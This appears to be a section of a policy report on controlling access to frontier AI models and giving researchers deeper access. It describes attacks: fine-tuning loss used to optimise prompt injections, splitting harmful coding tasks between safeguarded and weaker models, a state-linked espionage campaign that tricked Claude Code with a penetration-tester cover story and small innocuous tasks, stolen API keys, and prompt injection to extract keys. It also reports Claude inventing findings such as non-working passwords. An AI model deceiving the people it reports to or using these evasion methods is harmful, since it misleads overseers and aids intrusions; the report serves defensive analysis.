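A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a thief needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial also clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 40.

Even when an attempt fails, token probabilities can show an attacker whether a change brought the model closer to the desired answer. The loss reported by a fine-tuning API, which measures how far the model's output is from the customer's examples, can help in a similar way. Unlimited retries help attackers even if they see only text, but they usually need many more attempts without these other signals.

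Many providers now return only a few token probabilities or none. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers could instead use the training loss from Google's fine-tuning API as feedback. Prompt injections produced this way succeeded 65% to 82% of the time against Gemini models on a standard test, and attacks developed on one Gemini model also worked fairly often on others. The team told Google in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google restricted some of the training settings, which made the reported losses much less informative to an attacker.

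Identity checks would probably not have caught this attack. Labunets and colleagues used the standard developer interface, and they say Google could not have distinguished their training jobs from legitimate ones. Reducing the feedback works regardless of who the customer is, but it also affects developers who need the loss to see whether their training is going well. A provider could limit the harm to these developers by giving detailed loss figures only to customers it has vetted.

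MITRE's recommendations, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, include obscuring a model's outputs and limiting the number of queries. Query limits hinder the long search for a working attack more than the final test, which may take one request. Neither measure affects an attacker who practices on a downloaded model.

### Splitting the work between two models

An attacker can sometimes use a safeguarded model to prepare an attack without having to trick it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks have a difficult but innocent part and an easy but malicious one. The attacker can give the difficult part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse them.

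In one experiment, Jones and colleagues asked models for programs that worked but contained a deliberate security flaw, the kind of code an attacker might slip into open-source software. They used 100 programming tasks, each with three possible flaws. The Claude 3 models almost always refused, while several of the weaker models agreed but rarely wrote a suitable program. The researchers then had a Claude model write a sound program, without mentioning any flaw, and had a weaker model add one.

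| Weaker model | Success alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone but reached a 42.7% success rate with the largest Llama, the biggest gain in the experiment. Mixtral gained only six points from Opus and nothing from Haiku. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. Human security experts might have judged some programs differently, though probably not enough to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

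Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of the three Claude models, helped the largest Llama nearly as much as Opus did, so a provider that had restricted only its best model would have prevented very little. The stronger model would presumably matter more on harder tasks. Today's open-weight models are also far better than the weaker models of 2024, and some could write these programs unaided, so splitting a task between models now matters mainly for work that only a frontier model can do.

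Jones and colleagues also automated the splitting of tasks that people find hard to divide. The weaker model wrote related harmless questions, the stronger one answered them, and the weaker one used the answers to attempt the original task. Combining models also worked better than using either model alone for writing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

The usual controls do very little here because the safeguarded model receives a request that it should answer, such as one for a program that lets people upload files to a website. With an ID check, the provider would know who sent the request but would have no reason to object. A rate limit won't stop somebody who needs a single answer. Stored logs might help an investigator who later finds the altered program and searches for the original, but the provider has no record of the alteration.

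A provider can refuse unvetted customers' requests on a whole subject, as Anthropic did with most biology and chemistry requests when it launched Fable 5. This blocks some harmless-looking parts of a harmful project, but it also blocks legitimate work by many biologists. The same policy for programming would make a model almost useless.

### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

Attackers can also split up a job within a single model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company believes had Chinese state sponsorship. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

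The operators built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude helped carry out the attacks as well as prepare them. It explored the victims' networks, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted through the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

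Anthropic estimates from the number, speed and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that work succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for a long time. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the operation's extent and banned accounts as it found them. It also warned victims and the authorities, and later improved the classifiers that detect cyberattacks.

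The vetting Anthropic has since introduced would have made the cover story harder to maintain. In 2025 the operators only had to tell Claude that they were penetration testers. Someone who wants approval for that work today has to support the claim with evidence, though a government could still set up a convincing front company.

Rate limits would have helped less than one might expect. The spies sent several requests per second, faster than any human could type, but an honest company's coding agents can easily do the same, and the spies could have spread their requests over more accounts, as copiers do. Retained logs were much more valuable, because Anthropic needed them to connect tasks that revealed little separately and to tell the victims what had happened.

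### The same methods in more hands

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had taken up this way of working, from government spies to individuals. Several of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used Claude to test or refine an attack before using it:

| Operators | Reported scale | Preparation with Claude |
|---|---|---|
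| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Checked whether security products detected their malware and rebuilt it when they did |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two students | About 50 organisations targeted | Looked for unknown flaws in security products and tested attacks on their own copies |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations targeted, at least 14 breached | Developed and debugged an attack on websites in a test environment |
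| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days | Adapted one successful method to each new target |

The first two groups tested their tools before using them. Security products still caught some of the Russian-speaking spies' malware after it was in use, and the spies then had Claude help them change it and send it out again. The victims could not see what failed in the attackers' own tests, but Anthropic was better placed to see it because the attackers were using Claude for that work. When attackers prepare this way, the model's provider may be the only outsider who could notice before the attack begins.

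Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in this period, but none on Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos are a plausible reason, and this is some of the better evidence that they deter attackers. But Fable had been on sale for less than three months, and attackers who could do what they wanted with Opus had little reason to struggle with a better-guarded model.

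Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most dangerous users no longer differed from the rest in technical skill, but in how they organised the model's work into a larger operation. This is a reason to monitor sequences of requests as well as single ones, though the sample includes only people who got caught.

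### When the account belongs to somebody else

The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report ran the campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, switching between keys so that the requests blended in with the customers' own. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Even a perfect identity check doesn't stop an attacker who uses a stolen API key, because the attack appears to come from a customer the provider has already approved. That customer also pays for the usage. Anthropic requires members of its upper cybersecurity tiers to turn off API keys, which prevents this where the models are most permissive. Ordinary customers still need keys to connect their software, so the provider has to look for sudden changes in how they use them.

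Thieves can also steal the result of an identity check. The criminals who attacked the AI companies lured people to fake verification pages, let them complete a genuine check with another service, and took over the verified session. Anthropic doesn't report that they used this method against an AI provider, but requiring a photo of a passport would not have stopped them.

These criminals wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They used prompt injection to trick an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over keys for several providers' models. They then tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, and all of them failed. The stolen keys gave them only the access that the keys' owners had, and Anthropic had not given any customers access to the unreleased model.

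Attackers can buy access to a model instead of stealing it. MITRE lists the kind of resellers used in distillation campaigns as a source of help for hacking and phishing too, and notes that some sell access to hijacked accounts. A provider that identifies a reseller to stop copying may therefore also cut off some attackers.

### Where no single provider can see the whole

A company that sells access to a model sees little beyond the requests sent to that model. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 account of the spying campaign that it could observe only the use of Claude. OpenAI made a similar point in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, where it welcomed threat reports from Google and Anthropic because they gave a more complete view of the threats.

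Attackers use several models, so one company may see only part of an attack. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to improve automated phishing, which sends deceptive messages to steal passwords, and wanted to run it on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the preparation but not what happened on DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that it had already banned a person or group that Anthropic had recently described, so each company had held part of the evidence.

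Suppose every AI company investigates a customer after ten suspicious requests. An operation that sends 24 such requests to one company triggers an investigation, but one that sends eight to each of three companies does not. Sharing details of confirmed attackers, such as their network addresses and malware, helps against those whom at least one company has already caught. To catch an operation that splits its requests, the companies would have to share suspicions about customers, most of whom would be innocent.

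A refusal can also move part of an operation to where the model's provider can't see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, and only from these did OpenAI learn that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model's help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of people and used Chinese models run on its own computers.

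Blocking whole countries has similar limits. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, yet OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based there, that hid their location with virtual private networks. They used ChatGPT to write social media comments and make cartoons, most of which attracted little or no attention. An ID check would have been harder to get around than a location check, but requiring one from every user would be a heavy burden to impose to stop posts with so little reach.

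An AI company may see an influence campaign's material while people are still writing it, whereas a social network sees it only after publication. Anthropic says it loses sight of a campaign once the content is live and depends on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened next. Outsiders can also start an investigation. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to write radio news after a tip from a group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation.

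AI companies can also be victims of such attacks. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that Claude helped a team of researchers break into OpenAI in under 72 hours. In a real attack of this kind, Anthropic would have the record of the preparation and OpenAI would have the record of the break-in. To reconstruct what happened, the two companies would have to share their records with each other, even though they compete for the same customers.

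## How much access do outside researchers need, and must they hold the weights?

Outside researchers look for faults that a developer has missed or would rather not publish. They often ask for access that providers withhold to prevent copying and misuse, such as token probabilities, models without safeguards, or a view of a model's internals. Few researchers need their own copy of a frontier model's weights, but many need more than its text output. So far, companies have mostly given this extra access to testers they picked themselves.

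### What each kind of research needs

Bucknall and Trager sorted access into five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having background material such as its training data or related models of different sizes. They recorded the kinds of access used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Research area | Typical question | Access it needs |
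|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do, and will it do it? | Many automated requests, preferably fine-tuning |
| Robustness | How easily can someone make it fail? | Token probabilities, fine-tuning, gradients |
| Alignment | Can training make it more honest or less harmful? | Flexible fine-tuning, related models for comparison |
| Interpretability | Which internal processes produce its behaviour? | Viewing and changing weights and activations |

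Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a request. Gradients show how small changes to the weights or the input would alter the result.

Only six of the 66 papers relied entirely on an API. Five of those were evaluations, and none were among the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability. Most researchers at AI companies studied their employers' own models, while most academics used models they could download. The search began with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them, so the sample probably overstates how many researchers have inside access.

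A count of published papers also leaves out projects that nobody started. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that access strongly influenced what they worked on. One interviewee could not study how fine-tuning changes a model without permission to fine-tune it.

Eight interviewees complained about missing information, which can ruin a study even when the researcher has enough access to run it. In one case, a researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had never had such training.

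Bucknall and Trager therefore proposed a research API, a separate service for approved researchers. It would provide token probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models and better information about how the developer trained them. It would also keep old versions available so that others could repeat experiments. Access to old versions matters more now than in 2023. After OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027, nobody will be able to use its API to repeat the experiments in which training on insecure code made that model broadly misaligned.

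The proposed service would have tiers, with more trusted researchers getting more sensitive access. A board independent of the company's own research could assess each project. Bucknall and Trager admit that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and who belongs in each tier.

### What testers can miss when they see only text

A tester who only sends requests can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but can't prove that there are none. Suppose a tester tries n randomly chosen requests and sees no failures. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate p that still fits this result comes from

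(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the model could still fail once in 1,000 requests. At that rate, a service that answers ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily. The estimate also applies only to requests like the ones tested, so it can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a particular trigger.

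Casper and colleagues argue that audits need deeper access. One of their main reasons is that a tester who sees only outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If a request for help with a weapon fails, the model may lack the knowledge, its training may have led it to refuse, or an outside filter may have blocked the answer. These explanations imply very different risks if someone later gets round the filter. Fine-tuning the model or testing a version without safeguards can help tell them apart.

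Their most detailed example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could ask the same questions while claiming to be a conservative and then a liberal, and compare the answers. With access to the internals, the auditor could also check whether the model's activations record the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't be adjusting its answers to match those politics. This would be stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" will almost certainly record that, so the test would rarely rule out sycophancy.

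The tools for studying a model's internals were also immature when these arguments appeared. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident that no interpretability method was ready to support firm claims about safety. Another compared the field to neuroscience, which has made little progress in 30 years in explaining how the brain works.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit must at least test the model through requests and outputs. Such tests work on any kind of model and show how the system actually behaves, whereas documents describe what its developer intended. They also carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since some audits may need more than the minimum.

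*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, argues that how much access researchers need depends on the question they are studying. NTIA thinks that access to inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. One group told the agency that, to judge what a criminal could do with stolen weights, auditors need resources that simulate having them.

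Developers have good reasons to be careful. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its classifiers will learn how to defeat them, and that a leak of the evaluator's notes would help attackers. A dishonest evaluator could use an unrestricted model for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk for leaking know-how, because AI companies constantly hire researchers from one another. That reply is fair for trade secrets but weaker for security. The intruders who reached Mythos Preview apparently had help from someone at an outside contractor, and each new evaluator adds another organisation whose staff and computers the developer has to trust.

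### Giving depth without the weights

Companies can give researchers more access than ordinary customers in several ways while keeping the weights. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) surveyed six developers for the Mozilla Foundation. The first four examples below are from 2023 and 2024, and the last is from 2026.

| Kind of access | Example | What researchers could do | What they could not do |
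|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished models or models without safeguards | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 with 50 outside experts | Try early versions before release | Discuss the work freely, because of strict confidentiality |
| Token probabilities | OpenAI's API | See the five likeliest tokens at each step | See the full list directly |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Train on their own examples and look for hidden abilities | Run arbitrary analyses of the internals |
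| Supervised equipment | A public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference | Attack several companies' models without losing their accounts | Inspect the models' internals |
| Queries on usage data | Anthropic's pilot with three research groups | Ask their own questions about 250,000 conversations per group | Read any of the conversations |

Testing without safeguards is probably the most useful of these for judging dangerous abilities, because a refusal otherwise hides what a model can do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills with the cybersecurity safeguards off.

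Token probabilities save testers a lot of work when the behaviour they are looking for is rare. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer, a tester who sees only text needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the full list of probabilities, one request would be enough, though a list of the top five tokens would probably leave that answer out. Full lists can also reveal a model's last layer, so they are a good candidate to restrict to vetted evaluators.

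Remote inspection, in which the provider's servers run a researcher's analyses, goes further. In one version, the researcher develops an analysis on a mock model and mock data, and the provider then runs the finished code on the real system. The researcher has to trust the provider to run it honestly.

Keeping the weights on the server does not protect them if the results reveal too much. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to produce a new list, y:

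y = W × x

A researcher who sees enough of a linear layer's inputs and matching outputs can solve for its weights. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction and note that sharing a small part of the weights outright may be much safer. A service could reduce the risk by returning conclusions instead of raw numbers. For example, a researcher can train a probe to detect deception from a model's activations without seeing their exact values.

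Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much interpretability research could be done without exposing the model. One thought researchers could map which parts of a model produce an answer without learning its weights. Another expected even such a map to reveal much of the model's design. A third said that interpretability currently needs "full code access", partly because the work is exploratory. Researchers often need to see the result of one measurement before they know which to take next.

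Work on the provider's premises would suit such projects better. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A group that wrote to NTIA preferred the example of the New York Federal Reserve, which places a team inside every major bank in the city. On-site researchers can change their analysis as they go, and the weights never leave the building. But travel and supervision are expensive, and visiting researchers depend on the provider for nearly everything.

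Secure computing is meant to replace some of this supervision with technology. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that lets two parties run a calculation together without either seeing the other's secrets. An evaluator could keep test questions private while the company keeps its weights private. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

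Progress in letting outside researchers inspect closed models has been slow. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that researchers could not get the deeper access some projects needed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still described outside evaluators as often limited to sending requests and reading the outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning as well.

Developers can find it easier to share information than to grant access. For instance, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This statement revealed almost nothing about the model, but METR had to trust OpenAI that it was true.

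### Anthropic's experiment with usage data

Researchers can't use weights or an API to answer questions that are more about people than models, such as what work people hand to an AI and whether it saves them time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford ran their own studies on Claude conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had published independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

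The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for each conversation in the sample. Software then grouped similar answers, dropped groups that were too small, and gave the researchers descriptions and percentages. The raw conversations stayed on Anthropic's servers.

The Stanford group found that people used Claude for more serious work than earlier research had suggested. In over half the conversations, they delegated tasks that affected others or would be hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, they set the direction while Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time than older ones.

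The main weakness is that nobody can check Claude's answers against the conversations. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers not to draw conclusions about harm from such questions. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but outsiders could not, because each new set of results needed a privacy review. The outsiders practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, which contains more casual and creative use than the Claude data. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on real Claude data, and Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions.

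The sample also left out business and API customers, so researchers can't use it to study how companies use Claude in their own products or the copying that takes place through the API.

Anthropic could review the results for accuracy, privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people misuse Claude. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings that embarrassed the company. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed groups covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations, because those groups described how users had got round its safeguards. This seems a reasonable precaution, but someone studying how those safeguards fail would have lost the most relevant data.

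A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks testing the privacy protections by trying to identify users from the results, but could not identify any. It did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum size of each group.

The pilot was slow, though. The partnerships began in February, and two of the three groups had not finished their reports when Anthropic published in August. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew, and says the work involved makes the programme hard to expand. A young researcher without contacts there would have had little chance of taking part, although the company has since invited others to register their interest.

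### Government testers

Government institutes often get deeper access than academics. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers, and since 2025 its mandate has focused on national security. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access to their models, including tools that the public can't use and details of their safeguards. Both companies also worked with CAISI to find and fix weaknesses.

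This access depends on the companies' goodwill. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all released models without letting AISI test them first, despite voluntary commitments in 2023. The developers replied that AISI had not explained how its tests worked or how long they would take. Google and Anthropic later allowed some early tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, although it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards than public models and went only to approved Glasswing partners, so ordinary researchers could not test it in AISI's place after its release.

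Testers can also have deep access but too little time to use it. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that fail. Testers may therefore learn more from a month with a text-only API than from two days with access to the model's internals.

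Evaluators also have to protect what they receive. A tester that stores results from unreleased models and methods for defeating their safeguards is an obvious target for spies. On 1 October, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

### Selection, bans and limits on publication

Most outside researchers have no special agreement with a developer. They pay for an API or apply for free credits. In 2024, Anthropic took about four weeks to review an application and OpenAI took four to six. Harrington and Vermeulen complain that the companies did not clearly explain how they chose among applicants. They cite a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, which reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants.

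Companies can favour research that suits them without rejecting anyone for an obviously bad reason. OpenAI and Cohere listed the subjects that interested them most. Anthropic donated credits to a US government research programme but excluded safety research on its models. OpenAI acknowledged that its outside testers for GPT-4 came disproportionately from English-speaking universities in the US, Canada and the UK, and later recruited more widely.

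Researchers who test safeguards also risk losing their accounts. They ask for things that a provider forbids, so the provider may not be able to tell them from attackers. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners investigated whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Bans seemed fairly rare overall, but researchers who see a colleague banned may avoid sensitive subjects because they need their own accounts for the next project.

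Contracts can also restrict publication. Companies expect strict confidentiality from people who test unreleased models. Bucknall and Trager accept a similar restriction in their proposal, under which researchers who receive sensitive details about a model might not be able to publish results that depend on them. Confidential findings can help a company fix a fault, but customers and rival researchers learn nothing from them.

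### Legal protection and an independent gatekeeper

Researchers may also fear being sued or prosecuted. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without permission or beyond the permission given. In 2021 the US Supreme Court narrowed the ban on exceeding permission in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that someone who may use a database does not break the law merely by using it for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, tricking a chatbot through an ordinary account looks more like a breach of contract than hacking, but Harrington and Vermeulen still consider the law uncertain. The Department of Justice has promised not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Act, but companies can still sue.

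A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith and report what they find responsibly. In 2024, only two of the six companies in the survey, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an explicit safe harbour for security research. Harrington and Vermeulen could not tell whether any company's promise covered safety research, such as getting a model to produce racist text or dangerous advice. They recommend that companies cover both kinds of research.

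Such a promise would not stop an automated system from closing the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues also propose a technical safe harbour, in which researchers register their identity and plans in advance. If the provider's monitoring flags an account, staff can compare its activity with the plan before deciding whether to ban it. Providers should also give reasons for bans, and independent reviewers should hear appeals. A criminal could register too, but would have to give a name and a plausible plan, and would leave a record of any departure from it.

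If the company under study decides who acted in good faith, it can still use that power against critics. Harrington and Vermeulen want an independent body to choose the researchers and authorise their access. The proposals they discuss differ in how much power the company keeps. In 2022, Liang and colleagues suggested a review board whose recommendations the developer could reject. Longpre and colleagues propose giving several trusted organisations API access to share among researchers they know, and making each organisation responsible for any misuse.

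The second plan seems better for ordinary API research. It would spread the decisions among people who can judge a colleague's work, and the developer would know whom to call if something went wrong. It might also make the organisations cautious, since everyone could lose access if one member were dishonest. For unreleased models or internals, where a single leak could do lasting damage, the developer has a stronger claim to a veto on security grounds. An independent body could require the developer to explain a veto, so that it couldn't use security as an excuse to turn away an awkward study.

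### When an open-weight model will do

Researchers can avoid all these gatekeepers by downloading an open-weight model. They can inspect and change everything in it, keep the same version for years, and publish without asking anyone.

In 2023, open models were often a poor substitute for closed ones. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study abilities that appeared only in the largest models, such as letting a word like "x" stand for something and using it correctly later. GPT-4 could do this easily, while the open models of the time struggled. Today's best open-weight models are far stronger than GPT-4 was, so researchers who can afford the hardware can study many of those abilities without a closed model.

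Open models are most useful for finding out how something works in general. Researchers used them, for example, to develop many of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Open models are less reliable for predicting the size of an effect in another model. The ten harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals much more than Llama 2's, so a study of Llama 2 alone would have underestimated the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

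Even the direction of a result may not carry over from one model to another. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but another study found no such effect in the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Researchers with only the Qwen model might have concluded that the training was harmless.

Weights also don't include everything a researcher may need. Audits of LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, found racist material and images of child sexual abuse. The researchers could find these because they had the dataset, but a developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data.

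Researchers can only verify claims about a particular closed product by testing that product. Tests on an open model can't show whether the product's classifiers and monitoring work. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend testing these through the ordinary API or public interface, even when a special research service exists, because the company might connect researchers to a slightly different model from the one its customers use.

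## What have policy proposals and governments asked for?

AI companies still make most decisions about access. Most policy proposals would either make them explain those decisions or give others a say in them. Since 2026, the US government has helped choose who gets the strongest American models first, under rules it has kept secret. The European Union has a legal right to examine models, and three American states have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety plans, but none of them prescribes tiers of access.

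### Proposals for sharing the decision

Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, want AI companies to add rules about access to their safety frameworks, the published documents that set out how a company will handle dangerous abilities in its models. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed giving people who defend computer networks better access than everyone else, which it calls differential access. Toh and Jain would have regulators make access decisions instead of companies.

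| Proposal | Who decides | On what criteria | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kembery and Reed | The company | Tests of each kind of access, and the risk from each group of users | Outsiders who read the published procedure |
| IAPS | The company | How dangerous the model's hacking abilities are, and which defenders matter most | The company, unless a government takes part |
| Toh and Jain | A regulator or national AI safety institute | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record | The regulator audits the developer's evidence |

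Kembery and Reed's main tool is a grid. Each row is a group of users, from government institutes to the general public, and each column is a kind of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. Their example has four of each, so a company would have 16 decisions. For each, it would record whether the evidence shows that access is safe and useful, suggests it would do more harm than good, or is insufficient to tell. It would also commit in advance to conditions for granting and withdrawing access. For example, a company might promise to close fine-tuning to the public, but keep it for auditors, if tests showed that customers could remove the model's refusals.

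The proposal calls for companies to make these commitments early because a company can earn more from wider access even when that access also helps criminals. It also notes that OpenAI's framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but didn't define who counted as trusted. The plan's weakness is that the company still runs the tests and fills in the grid. The proposal suggests a detailed internal document and a shorter public one, so outsiders would mostly be checking the company's own summary.

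IAPS recommends that developers restrict access to a model's hacking abilities according to their risk. Developers would spread low-risk abilities as widely as they can, control the distribution of medium-risk ones, and give the riskiest only to selected defenders. Defenders would get access first even in the strictest case, because attackers may get similar abilities later and defenders need time to prepare.

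But defenders must also be able to use the model. IAPS researchers writing in Lawfare argue that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that companies design their programmes without seeing the whole threat, while the government has classified intelligence about who is attacking whom. That intelligence is a good reason for officials to advise on which hospitals or power companies need help first, but a weaker reason to let them decide which ordinary businesses may buy a model.

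Toh and Jain propose three tiers. Anyone could use the first, for learning, even anonymously, and its models could have open weights. The second, for research and business, would require more identification as models became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the third, for frontier models. A system's tier is the highest that any of four scores indicates:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose)

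A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. The regulator can move the model up a tier until the developer shows that its safeguards hold.

Taking the highest score makes it hard to miss a dangerous system, but easy to overrate a harmless one. Suppose an assessor has a 10% chance of scoring a harmless system too high on each of the four measures, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is

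1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Applied strictly, Toh and Jain's autonomy score could also reserve coding agents, a common programming tool, for vetted organisations. The score moves a system towards the top tier if it works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, which fairly describes today's coding agents.

They explain who would check the developer, but not who would check the regulator. They suggest an international standards body that would publish the criteria for each tier, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical rules. Developers and customers could then at least see whether a regulator had followed the criteria.

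Specialised biological models, which design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, need a somewhat different arrangement because many come from university groups with no staff to vet users. Under managed access, a group would keep such a tool on a server, or give it only to registered users with a legitimate need. Toh and Jain would place biological design tools in a higher tier than equally capable general models, because the worst harm they could cause is more severe. A regulator would then make a judgement that individual laboratories now make. But it would need narrower categories than "biology", or a tool for improving washing-powder enzymes would face the same restrictions as one for redesigning viruses.

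### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review of the strongest models.

The review begins with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will count. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two choose together.

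An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. The 30 days run before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may then have it to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet it.

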